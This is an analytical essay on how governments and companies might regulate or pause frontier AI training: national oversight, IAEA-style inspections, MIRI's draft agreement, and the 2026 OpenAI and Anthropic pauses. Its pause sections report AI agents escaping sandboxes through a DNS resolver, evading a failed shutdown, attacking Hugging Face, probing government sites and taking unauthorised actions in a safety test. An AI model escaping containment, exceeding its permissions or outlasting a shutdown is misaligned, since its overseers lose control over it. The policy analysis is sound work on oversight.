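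Advocates of light regulation doubt that regulators know enough to use these powers well. Officials also have reason to be too cautious, because everyone can see the harm from a dangerous model they approved, but nobody sees the medicine or software that a mistaken ban prevented. President Trump, who wants to keep the American lead over China, warned the states in late 2025 not to regulate AI. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating it anyway.

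An expiry date is one way to limit this kind of error. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, noted in its review of the June draft that all the provisions on CAISI would end after three years. Congress would then have to decide whether the centre was worth keeping. But the regulator might lose its powers just as models became most dangerous, merely because Congress was busy or divided.

The administration's conduct weakens its case for leaving the companies alone. Bullock describes how officials who had dismissed the national security risks of AI changed their position after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April. Two months later the Commerce Department issued its order. Because there was no AI statute, the government intervened through a law written for something else, in secret and with little review by the courts.

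### Expertise, capture, speed and relocation

A regulator can block models only as fast as it can evaluate them. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), an Institute for Security and Technology commentary on one plan for pre-release checks, makes this point about CAISI, which would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier model.

According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, the June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, in addition to fee income, and let it pay critical experts above the normal government scale. If five companies each produced six models a year that needed testing, the $100 million would come to $3.3 million a model, assuming CAISI spent all of it on testing. That may be enough for serious testing, but METR alone raised over two-thirds of CAISI's proposed yearly budget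 in six months. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, with only about five frontier companies, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

Private assessors also make it easier for companies to influence the regulator. Anthropic's October draft would have let companies pay their own evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators would then depend on the companies for fees as well as access. In a letter to the Senate, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and many other organisations asked the government to set binding standards and require independent audits. The regulator could go further by assigning evaluators to companies and paying the evaluators from a common fee. That would remove the commercial pressure, but officials and company staff would still tend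 to come from the same small group of experts and hope to work for each other.

Time is a bigger problem. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed. If training efficiency triples each year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train when the law passes would take only about 2 × 10^25 when it takes effect. Day-to-day procedures can also be too slow. Anthropic's draft gave evaluators 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent danger. In that time, 100,000 H100s can perform about 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold.

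The SAFE AI Act's emergency orders would be available almost immediately, which answers part of this objection. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act propose to avoid fixed rules that go out of date. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes independent verification, argued for a competitive market of verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes. Verifiers could update their tests much faster than Congress could amend a law. But if they compete for the companies' business, offering an easy test may be the quickest way to win it.

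A company could also respond to a national halt by training abroad. It could do this without moving its chips or staff, since researchers can run a cluster in another country over the internet, as Chinese companies have done with rented chips. A law that covered only data centres in the United States would encourage this.

A government can still regulate a company that trains its models abroad, and it can make access to its market depend on compliance, as the EU does. The United States is in an unusually strong position to do both because five American companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity. It can also attach conditions to exports of the chips that a foreign data centre would need. An American frontier developer would therefore find it very hard to relocate. Smaller countries have much less leverage, and a halt in Britain or France would probably just move the work elsewhere.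 American law also cannot bind a Chinese developer that trains in China on chips it already owns.

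## International agreements and agencies

A national halt applies only within one country, so a worldwide limit on AI would need an agreement between states, above all the United States and China. By early December 2026, neither had accepted a binding international limit on training frontier models. Researchers have proposed several institutions that could administer one. The hardest question for each is what it can do when a powerful member objects.

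### An inspectorate like the IAEA

Many proposals start from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. About 180 states belong to it. A board of 35 governments makes most decisions, by simple majority if it can't reach consensus. The regular budget is a little over €400 million a year, and the richest members pay the most. More than a third of the budget is spent on inspections, very roughly the price of 6,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips in 2025.

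Each state declares its nuclear material, and the inspectors check the declaration by measuring the material, sealing containers and watching the sites through more than 1,400 cameras. If the figures don't add up, the board can call for a special inspection. The agency can't force a state to accept one, but the board can report a refusal to the UN Security Council. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

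An International AI Agency built this way would receive declarations of chips and data centres, check them using the cameras, meters and re-runs described above, and report what it found. It could not itself stop a training run. If it reported the United States or China to the Security Council, that government could veto any response.

The IAEA also focuses on different states from those that matter most for AI. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear powers, which accept inspections only at civilian sites they offer, while states that have promised not to build weapons are subject to full inspections. An AI agency would have to begin with the two leading AI powers, so the closer precedent is the treaties under which Americans and Russians inspected each other. START I, signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 deployed warheads and led to hundreds of inspections in its first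 few years.

The IAEA inspects nuclear plants in Taiwan, which is not a member, under a three-way agreement that includes the United States. An AI agency could use a similar agreement to inspect TSMC's plants in Taiwan, which make most AI chips.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks

In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) cites the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties as evidence that states have accepted inspections and given up dangerous technologies before. He concludes that doing so for AI is not absurd, but he does not think the precedents show that it would be easy.

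Nuclear material carries a physical record of how it was processed. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent, while weapons generally use about 90 per cent, and an inspector can measure the difference in a sample. An AI chip used for a month to train a forbidden model is physically the same as one used to answer customers' questions. Counting chips is therefore quite like counting uranium, but verifying what the chips were used for has no good nuclear equivalent. A thief can also copy a finished model, which is impossible with uranium.

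AI also changes much faster than nuclear weapons. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, but the treaty did not enter into force until 1990. A 150-kiloton explosion was as destructive then as it had been in 1974. If AI training efficiency triples each year, as assumed earlier, even a two-year wait for ratification would make a compute threshold nine times looser.

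AI also differs from nuclear technology in its civilian use. A better power reactor does not bring its owner much closer to a bomb, but the abilities that make a model useful to a programmer also make it useful for building the next model. Governments own nuclear weapons, while private companies own frontier models and have customers for them. Scher compares AI with the ozone-destroying chemicals that the Montreal Protocol phased out. The market for those chemicals was around $10 billion, while Nvidia's shares were worth $4 trillion when he spoke. Market size and share value measure different things, but the industry that would lose money is clearly far larger this time.

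A nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage over rivals, but a superintelligence that nobody can control would endanger the country that built it too. This difference could make agreement on AI easier, but only if governments believe the danger is real. A government that expects to control the system will see mainly the advantage.

### Trading chips for oversight

States join the IAEA's system partly because it gives them access to civilian nuclear technology. In 2025 the British researcher Haydn Belfield proposed a similar bargain for AI chips, built on four institutions. National regulators would assess and approve large training runs in advance, collect reports on how data centres are used, and check models before release. An International AI Agency would monitor the regulators and certify those that met a common standard. A "Secure Chips Agreement" would bar countries without a certified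 regulator from importing advanced chips. The United States and its allies would train frontier models in a joint project with private companies.

If Brazil wanted 50,000 chips, it would pass a law, set up a regulator and invite the agency to check whether the regulator did its job. The agency would not need to inspect every Brazilian company. Civil aviation already works somewhat like this. A UN agency audits how well governments supervise their airlines, and the United States does not let airlines open new American routes if their governments supervise them inadequately.

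The design has a great practical advantage over a plain inspectorate, because a country that refuses oversight loses something it wants without anyone having to vote to punish it. But losing a certificate would stop only new deliveries, so the country could keep using its existing chips for several years.

The bargain is also weakest for the countries that matter most. The United States designs most of the chips, though Taiwan and the Netherlands could in principle withhold manufacturing and machinery. China buys foreign chips but also makes its own, and each denied shipment gives it another reason to make more. A joint project limited to American allies would add to this pressure by excluding China and giving it strong reason to build a rival.

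### A single joint laboratory

Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium in 2023. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban such development everywhere else, fund its laboratory together and share the benefits. Companies could still build narrow AI for particular tasks.

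A joint laboratory would solve some of the earlier problems. Governments would not have to determine what a rival's chips were training if their own scientists worked at the laboratory. The laboratory could also stop a training run without waiting for a court or a foreign government. Inspectors would still have to look for secret projects elsewhere.

Funding and voting would be much harder to agree on. CERN, the European physics laboratory, gives each member state one vote, charges each according to its national income, and spends around $1.5 billion a year. Matching OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025 would cost about $53 billion at that year's H100 prices, roughly 35 times CERN's annual spending. The United States would be unlikely to pay most of that for one vote among many, but votes in proportion to funding would give it control. Secrecy would also be difficult, because scientists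 from each member would need enough access to reassure their governments, and each additional person with access would increase the risk of a leak.

Hausenloy and his co-authors leave aside whether governments could be persuaded to accept the ban and what rules would enforce it. Their proposal is best read as describing what the world might look like if governments had already agreed to stop everyone else.

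### MIRI's agreement

MIRI's draft is the most detailed of these designs. It defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that capability, so the draft presumes that anyone who trains AI above its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

The July 2026 conference version by Scher and colleagues keeps the framework that MIRI published in November 2025. The larger changes came earlier, after the draft Scher presented in August 2025. That draft had 16 articles, a central International AI Agency and a limit on unmonitored clusters of about eight H100-equivalents. The current version has 15 articles and a limit of 16 H100-equivalents, and it relies on the American and Chinese governments, including their intelligence services, instead of a strong central agency. It also adds a list of approved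 training methods and a possible sequence of steps towards the agreement. MIRI now calls it an agreement rather than a treaty, which is mostly a change in presentation.

#### Who decides

An executive council would govern the coalition. MIRI proposes two initial members, the United States and China, and leaves open whether others would join. The council would appoint the director-general of a technical body, which would track chips, verify their use, test models and control research. All council decisions would require consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions.

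| Decision | What it takes | Can the US or China block it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Start a training run above 10^22 FLOP | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site | Yes |
| Pause a run | An order from the technical body | Yes, by vetoing the order |
| Tighten a threshold | The director-general for 30 days, then the council | Yes, after 30 days |
| Inspect a suspicious site at short notice | Consensus of the council | Yes, even if the site is its own |
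| Find that a country broke the rules | Consensus of the council | Yes, even if it is the accused |

These rules work well for approving training runs, because a run doesn't go ahead if the two governments disagree. They work less well for thresholds, because the old threshold stays in place if the governments can't agree to lower it, and better algorithms let developers train more capable models under it every month.

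The rules for suspected cheating in MIRI's draft are a serious flaw, because China and the United States could each refuse inspections of their own sites. MIRI models its challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it. MIRI's draft would be stronger if it copied that rule. Even so, no state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the chemical treaty, probably because a mistaken accusation is embarrassing.

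Once the council approved an inspection, the host would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Officials could watch the site in the meantime and search vehicles leaving it. These measures would stop someone from driving away with a few thousand chips, but not from deleting a training job, which takes seconds. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

To deal with a deadlock, MIRI proposes that the United States and China each keep their own means of checking and responding. The technical body would have to give both governments everything it learns, and either could act on credible evidence, with measures ranging from sanctions to sabotage. Enforcement between the two would therefore depend on what each could do to the other, as it did in the Cold War.

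Other countries would have little formal power. They could propose amendments, but an amendment would take effect as soon as the United States and China agreed on it. In return, under a version of Belfield's bargain, members could generally buy AI chips, while sales to non-members would normally be refused. The council members would pay for the technical body, which would spare poorer countries the cost but let the United States or China withhold the money it needs.

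A country could leave the agreement after giving 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice and has no comparable condition. A small country might comply under pressure, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China giving up its AI industry in order to leave.

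#### Chips and training

Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster above the limit, register it and bring it into a declared facility. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger centre and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now. Countries would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

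Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory. A plant they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and the council could cap yearly production so that nobody built up a stockpile before leaving the agreement. Likewise, if the technical body couldn't verify what a data centre's chips were doing, the owner would have to turn them off. Few of the verification methods are ready, so a strict reading of this rule could idle a large part of the world's AI chips at the start.

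Before any run above the monitoring threshold, the developer would submit its code, data and expected compute. The run could use only methods on the approved list. The technical body could make exceptions and allow larger runs for work such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles. Requiring both American and Chinese approval protects each country from the other's secret advances, but it also means that officials in either country could hold up a harmless project in the other as leverage in a trade dispute.

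#### Dangerous research

Better training methods make compute limits less effective, sometimes suddenly. By one estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of normal progress.

The draft restricts research on making general-purpose training more capable or efficient, spreading training across unmonitored sites, designing more efficient AI chips and improving how they are made. The technical body would class each topic as either banned or controlled, meaning allowed under supervision. A ban would also cover funding, teaching and publishing the work. Research on a particular application, such as medical diagnosis, could continue if it did not advance general abilities.

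Each country would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview people who had worked on restricted topics, follow where they were employed and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Researchers at MIRI estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, while some 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Officials could probably keep track of the first group, but the second is much larger, and an important idea may need only a few people and ordinary computers. Scher called verifying the research ban one of the plan's weak points.

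The legal precedent for banning the publication of machine-learning methods is unsettled. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it is created, even if a private citizen creates it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A ban on publishing machine-learning methods would affect far more people, and someone would almost certainly challenge it under the First Amendment.

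#### A staged start

MIRI doesn't expect governments to adopt all this at once. Its example of a route has six stages.

1. The United States and China promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. They begin tracking chips and fund research on verification.
2. They open secure channels between senior officials, give each other confidential yearly accounts of their most consequential AI systems and data centres, and announce major training runs in advance.
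3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking them, while other countries make commitments of their own.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers and governments use the time to work on controlling superintelligence and on its social and political effects.
6. Countries put the solutions into practice and build superintelligence safely.

This is a change of emphasis from *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanied a 2025 book by two of MIRI's leaders and advised governments against starting with smaller steps on the grounds that the situation was already out of hand. The newer draft still calls the stages a hypothetical path, not a recommendation. The early stages are the only ones governments might accept soon, but every year spent on them makes the later ones harder to verify.

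#### What the authors concede

Scher and colleagues say that the political will does not exist. They say restricting research is normally a bad idea and accept that a halt might have to last for decades. They acknowledge that governments could abuse the powers to track chips and researchers. The draft lets countries keep their chips, so a country that cheated would have less to build than if everyone had destroyed theirs.

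They nevertheless believe the agreement would be technically sufficient "if implemented today", a claim that was easier to defend in 2025. The draft lets people keep using existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. The drafters warned that if a model could do so, governments would have to control its use as well as training, which would be far more intrusive. By May 2026 Claude was writing most of the code that Anthropic merged. An agreement signed now would probably need either the controls on inference that the drafters hoped to avoid or the withdrawal of some models already in use.

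### What governments have agreed so far

Diplomacy on AI so far consists of talks and, in a few places, information sharing. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that chip export controls were kept out of the talks. Access to chips is the most valuable thing Washington could offer in exchange for oversight, so excluding it kept the proposal simple but limited its scope.

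During President Xi Jinping's state visit later that week, the two governments agreed on a communication channel for incidents and a regular dialogue about risks and benefits, Xinhua announced in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy noted in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit nevertheless ended without a formal AI agreement.

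*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a White House statement about a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and a Chinese statement about an AI dialogue. Both terms refer to AI in general, because Trump has renamed AI "Super Intelligence". MIRI uses almost the same word for something much narrower, so a treaty would have to settle on one meaning.

In November Bessent said the governments could exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, but he did not commit to slowing development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the next talks were still to come and that public statements did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

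The channel's value depends on those details. For example, they would determine whether the US government would have had to tell China when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, and whether it would have had an hour or a month to do so. Without a reporting rule, either government can still ask the other whether an attack was deliberate, which could prevent a dangerous mistake, but the channel gives neither a way to find out about an incident the other prefers to hide.

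Britain wants a broader agreement through the G20, a forum of large economies that it will chair in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced the plan in September, presenting Britain as an honest broker, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November he named it the "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

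- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks;
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these is a limit on training, though the first could become one if governments specified who may step in and when. The G20 includes the United States, China and most of the other countries in the chip supply chain, but not Taiwan. It has no permanent staff or inspectors, and its declarations are not binding. Britain plans to seek this agreement before passing its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the negotiations take too long, Britain could spend 2027 promoting standards it has no legal power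 to enforce on its own developers.

The United Nations created two bodies in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who write a yearly report on AI's risks and benefits but don't tell governments what to do. The other is a global dialogue where governments and others discuss AI policy. Its meetings are planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Both bodies give smaller countries a say that MIRI's council would not, but neither can inspect data centres.

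Technical cooperation is further along among the national AI institutes. Nine countries and the European Union launched a network of these institutes in 2024, and it has since run joint tests of models and compared methods. China was not among them. The work could give a future agency the common tests it would need, but the network has no authority over companies.

No binding international agreement limits the training of AI systems. The Council of Europe's binding convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, instead requires its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI.

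The incident channel belongs to the second of MIRI's stages, although the United States and China have not made the first stage's promise about cyberattacks. Next, they could agree to give advance notice of large training runs. Washington and Moscow have had an agreement since 1988 to announce launches of long-range ballistic missiles at least 24 hours ahead, with no limit on how many either side may launch. Satellites can't detect an unannounced training run as they can a missile launch, so a promise to give notice of training runs would soon raise the question of letting inspectors in.

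## How a pause would start, run and end

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or postponed some of their training in 2026, so AI companies now have some experience of what a pause involves. Whoever designs a pause has to decide what triggers it, what it covers, how long it lasts and how it ends. A pause that covers too little, or ends for no particular reason, may hardly slow AI development.

### The parts of a pause

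A pause can begin on an agreed date, after an accident, when a model fails a safety test, or when it crosses a threshold. A date is the easiest to write into an agreement, but it doesn't depend on how dangerous the models are by then. An accident convinces people that the danger is real, but only after someone has been harmed or narrowly escaped harm. A failed test or a crossed threshold can start a pause before that, but somebody has to run the test, and a company that expects to fail may delay it.

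The scope determines where the effort goes instead. Each row of the table adds a restriction to those above it.

| What developers must stop | What they can still do |
|---|---|
| Pretraining larger models | Improve existing models through reinforcement learning |
| All training of stronger models | Use the models they have to find better training methods |
| Using AI for research on capabilities | Do that research themselves |
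| All research on capabilities | Build data centres for the day the pause ends |
| Building data centres | Serve customers and do safety research |

The measures in the later rows stop more activity, but all except the ban on building data centres are also harder to check. Safety research normally continues during a pause, since the usual reason for pausing is to learn how to build the next models safely. The line between safety research and the work a pause would stop isn't sharp, however, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product.

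A pause can also fail because of how it is set to end. If governments stop all training until AI is "safe" but don't say what would show that it is, the pause becomes permanent. Nobody can prove that a model will be harmless before it is trained, so an official with doubts can always find grounds to extend the pause. A pause of fixed length, such as the six months the 2023 petition asked for, may achieve nothing, because companies can spend the time preparing their next runs and start them on the first permitted day, whether or not anyone has learned anything about safety.

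A restart test avoids both outcomes by specifying what evidence is needed, who judges it and what happens if the judges can't agree. In a deadlock, training restarts if the pause expires unless a regulator renews it, but stays stopped if the pause lasts until the regulator lifts it. MIRI's draft treaty uses the stricter default for large runs, which need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors.

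### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It attributed the pause to the July attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety rules.

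After the attack, OpenAI halted research jobs in which its frontier models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, then reviewed each kind of job before letting it resume. It moved safety research to the more secure systems first. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after the two weeks ended, while staff used smaller runs to look for misbehaviour. Under new monitoring rules, staff were also expected to pause any activity that set off a top-priority alarm unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring used compute equal to roughly 20 per cent of the inference compute being monitored.

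These measures did not prevent another escape. On 20 September an agent was taking an information-search test that should have had no internet access. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reports that the agent could still reach a DNS resolver, which turns website names into numerical addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. A regulator who ordered a halt would depend on the same kind of shutdown mechanism.

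On 25 September OpenAI announced that it had again paused work on its newest models. It stopped training, evaluation and inference with tools, but ChatGPT and the service it sells to software developers kept running, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报.

OpenAI described the condition for restarting in two ways. Its technical report, which Kahn quotes, said training would stay paused until the company had "both validated that the gap is resolved and performed additional red-teaming" (attacking its own system to find weaknesses). An outsider could check whether OpenAI had done both. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes a statement that the company would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which only OpenAI can judge because it depends on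 the company's own confidence.

The pause lasted about four weeks. On 23 October OpenAI said it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Training and testing now took place in offline environments behind several layers of isolation, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. OpenAI had used its strongest models to attack these environments, and the attacking agents escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and passed messages between tasks that were supposed to be separate. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the company also disclosed a flaw in widely used software.

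This pause was the closest to complete of the year's pauses, with a clear trigger, a defined scope and a condition for ending that led to real work. But OpenAI designed the test, was the company being tested, and judged the result. METR's published tests covered only the system as it stood in July.

The test also covered only whether an agent could escape, which engineers can investigate by attempting it themselves, and did not establish whether the next agent would try to. 北京商报 reports that the agent in September had tried to escape even though its training already penalised such behaviour, and that OpenAI decided to abandon that training run and begin a new one with more measures to correct the model's behaviour. There is no agreed test for whether those measures have worked. OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as other problems emerge.

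### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

In mid-August, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026). But about two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) traces that decision to two incidents reported in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

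The public learned of this pause, like OpenAI's in July, only after the fact. A rival could not have matched a pause it didn't know about. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Nolan the pauses were a good first step, but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

In November Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company had decided to require better alignment and security than it then had, particularly to protect its model weights. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The delay is unusual because Anthropic triggered it by raising its own standard before anything went wrong. *Anthropic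 CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary. Neither account mentions a test that outsiders could use to check whether Anthropic had met the new standard.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, cites a model from the AI Futures Project, where he works and which also produced Plan A. The model suggests that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. The two judgements are compatible because a six-week delay may lose Anthropic a good part of its lead over OpenAI, but Anthropic's researchers can keep working and only the start of one pretraining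 run is delayed.

#### Two weeks or three months

The same essay announced an experiment addressing recursive self-improvement. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. During that time, the company can still use the new model for other work and continue capabilities research with older models. Amodei suggested that legislation require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend.

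The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström found the 14-day wait almost absurd. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of full self-improvement from the point where nobody can stop it. The waits would then total 84 days. He had earlier compared Amodei's approach to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, but after seeing the numbers he thought slowing only to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison.

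Häggström's calculation is generous to Anthropic, as he recognises, because it assumes no progress during each wait. In the AI Futures Project's model, older AI systems continue the research during the wait. Lifland reports that a 14-day wait applied throughout the period of rapid progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and the estimate for the longer wait assumes that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in an AI model. A company that decided for itself which models "advance the frontier" could easily apply the wait less often.

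One can reply to Häggström that Amodei called the wait an experiment and a "first small step", and did not claim it would make self-improvement safe. Lifland considers the wait non-negligible and sees value in practising the technique. That seems right, as long as somebody checks how well the practice works. To keep the rule, Anthropic has to track which model does which research, separate capabilities work from safety work, and stop its engineers from using their best tool. A regulator would need to know how well each of these measures works before imposing a 90-day wait on everyone. METR's staff inside the company could find out and publish the result.

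But 14 days is close to trivial as a slowdown. Häggström's deeper complaint is that Amodei thinks a longer wait is desirable but won't adopt it until his competitors do. Häggström believes that a company on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its rivals do, a position its supporters call SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Whether stopping alone would help depends largely on how fast rivals would catch up.

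### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared on 30 November, OpenAI proposed limits that would apply to all the leading companies. *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, sets out two principles (quoted in Downes, 2026). There should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and developers should have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before going beyond each successive capability threshold.

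Under the proposal, developers would advance to a limit, pause, and move on to the next limit once they had shown that their safeguards were good enough. In principle this settles how a pause ends, because the same rule sets both when to stop and when to restart. OpenAI suggests perplexity as the yardstick.

The proposal lacks almost everything that would make the rule binding. It sets no number for the first limit and no date for companies to adopt it, and it doesn't settle who would decide whether the safeguards were sufficient. In 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* said that people around the world should decide democratically on the bounds for AI systems, but admitted that the company didn't yet know how to design a mechanism for this, and three years later the proposal still doesn't include one.

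According to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), Altman added that the limits could rise "as confidence in safety measures increases and as human capabilities grow". The second condition could undo the rule if "human capabilities" includes what people can do with AI. A programmer with a strong AI assistant can do far more than one without, so every better model would raise the limit on the next one. Downes called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits, which is a fair criticism of its current wording, though harsh on the principle.

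A limit also requires the other companies to take part. In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (2026) reports that Altman told OpenAI's staff in September that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause or slowdown with its rivals, but that some might refuse. American antitrust law also restricts agreements between competitors to limit output. That may be why Anthropic has asked for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for pacing, and it is one reason a government might have to approve or impose the limits.

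### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, published in July 2026, proposes a much longer pause as part of a joint American and Chinese programme. Its dates illustrate what the group would like governments to do, not what it predicts they will do. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, was a forecast, as co-author Daniel Kokotajlo explained to Lawfare. The economist Li Gan gives Plan A's main steps in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), and a short summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A*, adds detail about the years between them.

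1. **2029.** The United States and China agree not to race to superintelligence. The technology for checking the agreement takes one to two years to develop.
2. **Early 2030s.** AI continues to improve rapidly in monitored data centres.
3. **2035.** Both countries pause frontier development when AI reaches the level of top human experts. They declare their compute, and inspectors count the chips and audit the data centres. Training takes place only in audited clusters, and each country makes its research transparent.
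4. **2035 to 2040.** Researchers work on aligning more capable systems.
5. **2040.** Frontier development restarts.

Pausing this late would have advantages. People would already have AI as good as the best human scientists, so they would lose fewer of AI's benefits, and alignment researchers could use these systems in their work. But the systems could also do AI research, so the pause would need the controls on use that MIRI hoped to avoid. Anyone who stole a copy could use it to do top-level research for a secret project.

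The timetable could fail at the start or near the end. It works only if the two governments agree and build their inspection system before AI passes the level of top experts. It also assumes that people would need about ten years to build useful amounts of compute that nobody can track. If those ten years begin with the agreement in 2029, they end a year before the restart.

According to Lifland, the group aims to prevent the development of existentially dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to build it safely. Researchers might reach that point in 2037, or still not have reached it in 2040, so the arrival of 2040 would not show that training can safely restart. Governments following the plan would need to agree in advance on what evidence would justify high confidence, and on whether training stays stopped if the two sides interpret that evidence differently.

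Its authors no longer want to wait until 2029 to slow AI development. In December Lifland wrote that it would be best to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate an agreement such as Plan A or MIRI's. If China proved determined to race anyway, he wrote, the United States should resume as slowly as it could without losing.

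### The arguments against pausing

Amodei gives three reasons for opposing a general pause: democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first, AI has great benefits, and companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that companies could not build AI safely. Other critics worry about what happens when a pause ends.

#### Chips pile up

If a pause stops training but not the construction of data centres, developers will restart with far more chips. Capabilities could then jump within months, leaving people less time to notice problems than if nobody had paused.

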